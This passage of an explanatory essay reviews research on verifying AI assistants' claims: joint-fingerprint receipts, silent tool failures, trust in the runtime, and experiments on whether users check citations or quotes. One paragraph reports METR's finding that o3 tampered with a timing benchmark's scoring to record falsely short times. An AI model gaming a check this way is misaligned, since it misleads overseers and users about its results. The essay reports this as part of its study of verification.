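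Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this by computing one fingerprint from all the parts together:

joint fingerprint = SHA-256(claim, its place in the answer, cited passages, source version, ordered events)

The record gives the claim's place as the exact range of characters it occupies in the recorded answer. For each passage, it includes the document, the position, the quote and a fingerprint of the text. The source version also records whether the agent had permission to read the document. The events list everything the agent did up to its answer, in order. The checking software rebuilds each part from the stored files and recomputes the fingerprint. If the earlier winter's quote replaces the right one, the fingerprints don't match.

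The researchers made ten kinds of substitution in valid receipts, 128 times each, such as swapping a claim, passage, log or source version while leaving the other parts intact. The software caught 1,275 of the 1,280 substitutions, including every source version swap. It wrongly rejected about 0.3% of valid records.

Simpler arrangements did much worse than the joint record, which revealed 99% of swaps when the researchers moved a claim to another record. A citation stored alongside a separate log revealed 18%, and giving the two a shared run number raised this to only 23%. The run number caught 95% of swaps between runs, but it does not identify which sentence of the answer belongs with which passage.

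Creating and checking a joint record took about 2 milliseconds, while a full rerun of the agent took about 17 seconds. The software can check the stored files without rerunning the agent.

### Valid records of misleading claims

Hu and colleagues also altered each of 16 valid receipts in ten separate ways. Nine of the changes damaged the record, for example by altering a quote or reordering the events, and the software rejected all 144 of the resulting receipts. The tenth change made the claim misleading but left the record well formed and kept enough of the source's words for the software to accept all 16 receipts.

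It did so because it judged support by counting words. The rule accepts a claim if the passage contains the claim itself or at least half of its distinct words. For example, the invented health report contains the sentence "Of 515 eligible patients at Ashgrove, 412 received the vaccine (80%)". The rule accepts the false claim "Of 640 eligible patients at Ashgrove, 412 received the vaccine" because nine of its ten words and numbers are in the passage.

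Hu and colleagues therefore report a record's integrity separately from support. They tried several ways of judging support on 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had labelled:

| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 93.8% | 99.0% |
| Word overlap | 32.3% | 88.5% |
| Model judge | 12.0% | 88.5% |
| Word overlap with extra rules | 7.3% | 85.4% |

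The extra rules require every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage. They also reject a claim that contains one word of a listed pair, such as "opened" and "closed", if the passage contains the other. These rules would reject the claim about 640 patients. They would apparently accept "Of 515 eligible patients at Ashgrove, 412 refused the vaccine", because "received" and "refused" is not one of the 23 listed pairs.

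The rules did slightly worse on kinds of error that the researchers had held back while developing them, accepting 9.4% of the unsupported claims, compared with 12.5% for the model judge. Both methods are far better than treating a valid receipt as a sign of support, but a person who reads the quote should easily understand the word "refused".

### Tools that fail without an error message

Even when the claim matches the tool's output, the output may be useless. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) studies failures in which a tool returns bad data in the expected format, such as a negative price. It cites a production system in which a saved error page replaced the real content, and the model turned it into a confident, made-up analysis. People reading the output were the first to notice 70% of that system's silent failures. A signed receipt would have accurately recorded the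 call and the error page's fingerprint.

Panthi and Abdelfattah's software extracted 15,041 rules from the normal tool results of 400 workflows without faults, such as that a certain field is always present or a certain number is always positive. If a new result breaks a rule, the software passes it on unchanged and adds a warning that names the broken rule and lists other tools the model could use. The paper calls this warning a receipt, but it is meant to advise the model, not to prove to a user what happened.

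The researchers planted faults in 80 difficult workflows and gave them to four models. The models completed 35 of 320 attempts (10.9%) without the warnings and 90 (28.1%) with warnings that listed other tools. The list seems to explain the improvement, since warnings without it brought no gain in a separate experiment. Suggestions of what to try next apparently helped the models more than a precise diagnosis.

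The software did worse on faults that came from someone who had studied reports of real incidents but had not seen the kinds of rule the software uses, catching about 46% of them. It caught 25 of 30 that broke a rule about structured values, such as numbers, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. In the clinic example, the software could learn to reject a negative vaccination rate, but it probably couldn't learn to reject a paragraph from the wrong winter.

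The warnings didn't raise the completion rate for tasks with these faults, partly because the models completed about two-thirds of them without warnings. But completing a task is weak evidence that its data were right. Wrong values spread to later steps in roughly a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of the runs where they spread still counted as successes.

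To test the software on ordinary data, the researchers ran it on 53,078 recorded responses from 427 public tools, and it flagged 0.8%. Some flagged responses contained error messages even though the tool had marked them as successful. The researchers didn't confirm every flag, so the 0.8% is not a failure rate.

### Whom the user still has to trust

Signed records protect a user from a model's false claims about its tool runs, but she has to trust whoever operates the runtime. In Basu's design, the same key creates and checks the signatures, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. If the company behind an assistant holds the key, "Fully Verified" is the company's claim about its own product, and the receipt doesn't protect the user if the company is dishonest or careless.

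Hu and colleagues likewise assume that the runtime records events accurately. Their software computes the fingerprint after the agent answers, so a false entry in the log would also get a valid fingerprint. They suggest adding outside evidence, such as a signed log whose entries can't be changed once added, or hardware that verifies the software running on it. They did not test a runtime that records false events.

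The user also has to trust the tool, and a model may be able to tamper with it. METR, a nonprofit that assesses what AI systems can do, asked o3 to make a program run faster. In 5 of 24 experiments, o3 tampered with the scoring instead, for example by changing the timing functions to record an implausibly short time. OpenAI includes this result in its system card. A receipt for the timing program would have accurately recorded the call and its output, even though the time in that output was false.

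Finally, she depends on the source being right and on someone having judged correctly whether it supports the claim.

She can avoid some of this by repeating the work. If she reruns the clinic program on her own computer, she doesn't need the company's record. She can also open her mailbox and count Alice's emails, but to repeat the assistant's search she needs its exact terms. Basu's receipt contains only a fingerprint of those terms, so the interface would also have to show her the search request.

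## Whether readers check

A user who doubts an assistant can count the emails in her mailbox or rerun the clinic program, but she has to decide it's worth the trouble. The evidence suggests that people seldom check. A link or quote that nobody looks at may still change how much readers trust the answer, whether or not the source deserves that trust.

### Clicks that people report and clicks that browsers record

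In a 2026 survey of people in the United Kingdom by the Association of Online Publishers, 26% of users said they click the links that chatbots such as ChatGPT give as sources, according to The Brussels Times. The figure was 34% for Google's AI search mode and 41% for search results without AI. The association has an interest in low figures because its members lose visitors when people don't click. But people also tend to overstate habits they consider good, so the true share could be lower.

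Many respondents seem to judge a source by its name. 90% would believe the chatbot if they recognized its source as trustworthy, compared with 10% if they recognized it as untrustworthy and 25% if it was neither. Strong opinions about a source also led about a third of them to look no further than the answer. This habit offers some protection against an answer based on a joke website, but not against a link to a respected page that doesn't support the claim, which was a common fault in the research reports that Onweller and colleagues audited.

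Browsing records don't depend on what people remember or want to admit. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses records from 900 US adults who agreed to share them. The Pixel Envy blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes the main results. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked a link in the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

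The 26% and the 1% can both be right because they measure different things. The 26% is a share of people surveyed about chatbots, while Pew's 1% is a share of visits to Google's results pages. Someone who opens a source once in every fifty answers can truthfully say that she clicks on sources.

Google objected that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The comparison between 8% and 15% has a weakness, because Google doesn't show summaries at random. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries through Google in seven countries. Summaries appeared for 49% of the questions but only 4% of the searches for a particular website. People who search for a website intend to click on it, so searches without a summary would probably get more clicks anyway. This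 difference doesn't explain why people so rarely clicked the links in the summaries themselves.

People may check more carefully when a question is important, and an average over all searches would hide this. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people, who preferred search engines to chatbots without citations for high-stakes questions, partly because search engines let them see where information comes from. But these are again self-reports, and a person who opens a source may only want to read more about the subject.

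Low click rates would matter less if many people read the same answer. If ten thousand people read a newspaper article and 1% look up its source, a hundred people could notice a mistake and report it. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person, and if she doesn't check it, probably nobody will.

### Trust in random citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. They recruited 303 people online and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Each citation was a number that showed its web address only when the participant hovered over it. Some participants got addresses from a Google search for the answer's text, while others got addresses chosen at random from earlier participants'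 questions.

Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be chance, so a single bracketed citation seems to have had most of the effect.

After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, Ding and colleagues estimated that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. The estimate for random citations was 0.27 points lower, which leaves a gain of about 0.13. They state in their abstract that even random citations increased trust, but they don't report a test of that 0.13-point gain. They did compare uncited answers with answers whose random citations participants had looked at. Trust in the latter averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for uncited answers.

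It's also hard to explain why random citations did worse than relevant ones. Participants had to move the mouse over a citation number to tell which kind they had, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For those few answers to lower the overall average by 0.27, their ratings would have to be almost 3 points lower, but they averaged 7.55, which is far too high. Some of the gap may come from chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got relevant ones. The analysis treats all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

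People gave lower ratings to answers when they had looked at the citations. They may have looked because they already doubted the answer, or looking may have caused the doubt. Ding and colleagues expected people who found a random citation to trust the chatbot less afterwards, but these participants' later ratings showed no significant change. Some may not have realized that the cited page was irrelevant, because a web address shows only which site a page is on.

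### One bad link among several

Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment in 2024, with 4,927 US adults. They collected Google's AI answers to nine queries about subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. One group saw the answers with links and another saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on a 7-point scale, and the researchers averaged the five ratings.

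The links raised trust by 0.09 points, or about 1.5% of the rating scale's range. To see how often chance would produce such a difference, the researchers randomly shuffled participants' group labels 500 times. About 3% of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large, so the effect is probably real but very small.

For seven of the queries, the researchers also made a second version of the answer with one bad link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Participants trusted these versions just 0.02 points less, a difference that could be due to chance, and didn't spend noticeably more time on them.

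Li and Aral's experiment suggests that people rarely react to one bad link in an answer. They conclude more broadly that links increase trust even when they are invalid, but they didn't test answers in which all the links had been replaced. Their result for links to irrelevant pages is much less certain than the one for broken links. It comes from only two queries, and its margin of error is about 0.13 points, which is more than the entire effect of adding links.

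One of Google's own answers shows the danger better than the altered ones. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included higher spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation (falling prices), and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the link could have spotted the mistake from the title, yet participants trusted the answer significantly more when it had links.

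Participants with links spent about six seconds longer on each question, and the difference shrank after the first three questions. They also made 0.33 more clicks per question, but this includes clicks anywhere on the page. Six seconds is long enough to glance at a web address or a headline but not to check an article.

Citations added only a little trust in both experiments. One reason may be that people already trusted the answers without them, rating their trust at 7.73 out of 10 in Ding and colleagues' study. Ratings also don't show what people would do with an answer, and neither experiment measured whether a citation led people to act on a false claim they would otherwise have doubted.

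Highlighting in the text had a larger effect than links. Li and Aral showed another group the answers with some statements highlighted in green if they had a valid source, or in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, and by more when only the orange marks appeared. A warning in the answer can evidently influence people who would never open a source. But participants rated whole answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they doubted the right statements. Those who saw highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each question than people who saw plain answers.

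### Rejecting wrong answers

Users need to accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A design that only lowers trust will make them reject more of both. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies of this problem. In the first, the researchers had people think aloud as they read models' answers, to find out which features affected their reliance. In the second, they varied those features in a controlled experiment.

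One study identified providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies in an answer as promising ways to encourage appropriate reliance. It also found that sources and explanations interact, so designers can't assume that adding a source will have the same effect on every kind of answer. The study recommends testing such changes with users before release.

This result is more hopeful than those of the trust experiments, but compatible with them. A relevant source lets a reader discover that an answer is wrong, while a random or broken one may make her trust the answer a little more without giving her anything to check. She can benefit from a relevant source only if she reads enough of it to tell it from a random one.

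Doctors are better able to judge a medical source than most readers. Carl, Hetz and colleagues ran a randomized study in uro-oncology, which covers cancers such as bladder and prostate cancer (*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution*, 2026). They built UroBot, a chatbot that retrieves documents and shows references and previews of the source text in each answer.

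The systematic review *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* summarizes the results. UroBot used GPT-4o, and the researchers compared it with ChatGPT:

| | UroBot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of recommendations | 73% | 50% |
| Source attribution | 74% | 30% |
| Verifiability | 84% | 35% |

Physicians also trusted UroBot more. Some of that trust was deserved, since its recommendations were more often correct. The study can't show how much of the trust came from the references and previews, because UroBot's answers also drew on retrieved documents. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the same UroBot answers with and without the previews, as Li and Aral did with Google's links. A high verifiability score also doesn't show that a busy doctor would use the previews.

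### Quotes are quicker to check

The trust experiments used links, which hide the evidence until the reader opens them. Defenders of citations can argue that people would check more if the evidence were shorter and closer to the claim. The best measurements of the effort of checking come from Worledge and colleagues' comparison of quotes with rewritten text. Their 31 annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid to do small tasks.

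The researchers timed how long each annotator took to decide whether a sentence's citations fully supported it. They divided each time by that annotator's average for quoted answers to adjust for differences in reading speed. No annotator checked citations for the same question in two forms, because the second check would have been easier.

For the main comparison, GPT-4 wrote an answer made up mostly of quotes, then rewrote it in three ways, each freer than the last. The researchers calculated the citation recall in the table from their counts of sentences without full support.

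| Form | What GPT-4 did with the quotes | Average length | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | Joined them with a few words of its own | 57 words | 90% |
| Paraphrased | Reworded them but kept their content | 60 words | 89% |
| Condensed | Shortened them and drew conclusions | 33 words | 85% |
| Free | Added further information | 38 words | 76% |

Worledge and colleagues found that paraphrasing a sentence made it take over 40% longer to check, even though its content was supposed to stay the same. Sentences that GPT-4 wrote without sources, and to which other software later added citations, took the longest, about three times as long as quoted ones. They averaged 3.1 citations each, compared with 1.2 for quoted sentences, so annotators had more to read.

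Missing support was also easier to notice in the quoted answers. Of their sentences that lacked full support, 68% had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In the condensed answers, 67% of such sentences had a relevant citation that supported only part of the claim, which a reader can discover only by comparing the sentence with its source.

Quotes, however, can leave readers to work out the answer themselves. One question was whether the directors of two films, *La vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer strung together four passages about the films and their directors but never answered the question. The condensed answer began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British.

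The times are for single sentences, which makes quotes look somewhat better than they would to someone checking a whole answer. The quoted answers contained 1,381 sentences to check in total, while the condensed ones contained 776.

The bigger limitation is that the researchers paid the annotators to check. The annotators' times measure how much work a check takes, but not whether an ordinary reader would start one. SymGen's user study has the same limitation.

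### A proposal for answers built from quotes

The 2026 LessWrong post *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* proposes putting the evidence where readers can't easily miss it. For a factual question, the system would take these steps:

1. It finds a primary source, such as a court filing or a research paper, in preference to a news report about it.
2. It answers with an exact quote that is long enough to make sense on its own.
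3. It names the person who wrote or said the words.
4. A small, fast model checks that the quote matches the source.
5. The interface lets the reader expand the quote into the full document, with the quoted passage highlighted.

The post's author also published instructions that make Claude answer roughly this way. Claude writes a summary of under 100 characters, followed by a quote of two to six sentences with the most important ones in bold. A link below the quote jumps to the passage where possible. If Claude can't find a reliable source, it has to say so rather than guess at the wording.

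Readers of the post objected that this works only when someone has already written the answer at a suitable level. The author agreed that most requests to chatbots aren't like that. For summaries and explanations, the proposal would let the system answer quickly from memory while it searches for sources. Another copy of the model would then write an explanation from those sources and check that each claim has a source. The interface would label the model's own inferences and show the original passages beside the text. When more is at stake, a stronger model would also look for evidence against the answer, which could help with the cherry-picking that worried GopherCite's developers.

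Copyright is another obstacle to checking. One commenter reported that Claude's instructions in its consumer app forbade quotes of more than 15 words. The example quote about Ashgrove and Millbrook has 17 words, so a strict limit would cut off the last two figures, including the number of eligible patients at Millbrook. Another commenter complained that the app shows a pop-up whenever a user opens an outside link, which adds a click to every check.

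### How much of the reply researchers have tested

The post doesn't report a trial with users, but some other experiments tested parts of the idea. The checking times that Worledge and colleagues measured support the claim that quotes are easier to check than rewritten text. GopherCite's raters, who saw the quote beside the answer, paid attention to it, since they rejected nearly all the human-written answers when a random sentence replaced the real evidence. Ding and colleagues' participants, who had to move the mouse to see even a web address, were far less sensitive. The comparison favours visible quotes, but it isn't a fair test, because the raters' job was to judge the evidence.

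The button that expands a quote is meant to help readers spot quotes taken out of context. In a sample of 1,383 citations in the quoted answers, Worledge and colleagues found three that didn't support their claims, all because the quotes were taken out of context. In one example, an answer about property rights in India quoted a statement from a true-or-false quiz for students. A reader who expanded the quote would have seen the quiz instructions. Nobody has tested how many readers would press the button, but Pew's click data suggest that few would.

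None of these experiments tested whether people who see quotes in an answer choose to check more often or accept fewer false answers. Researchers could test both by giving two groups the same mixture of true and false answers, with links for one group and quotes for the other. Participants would have to be free to skip checking, as they are in everyday use.

Some of the false answers should have an accurate quote that supports only part of the claim, like the one about when to start low-dose aspirin in pregnancy. If quotes led people to reject more false answers while still accepting the true ones, that would be good evidence for the proposal. If people accepted more answers of both kinds, the quotes would only have made the system more persuasive.
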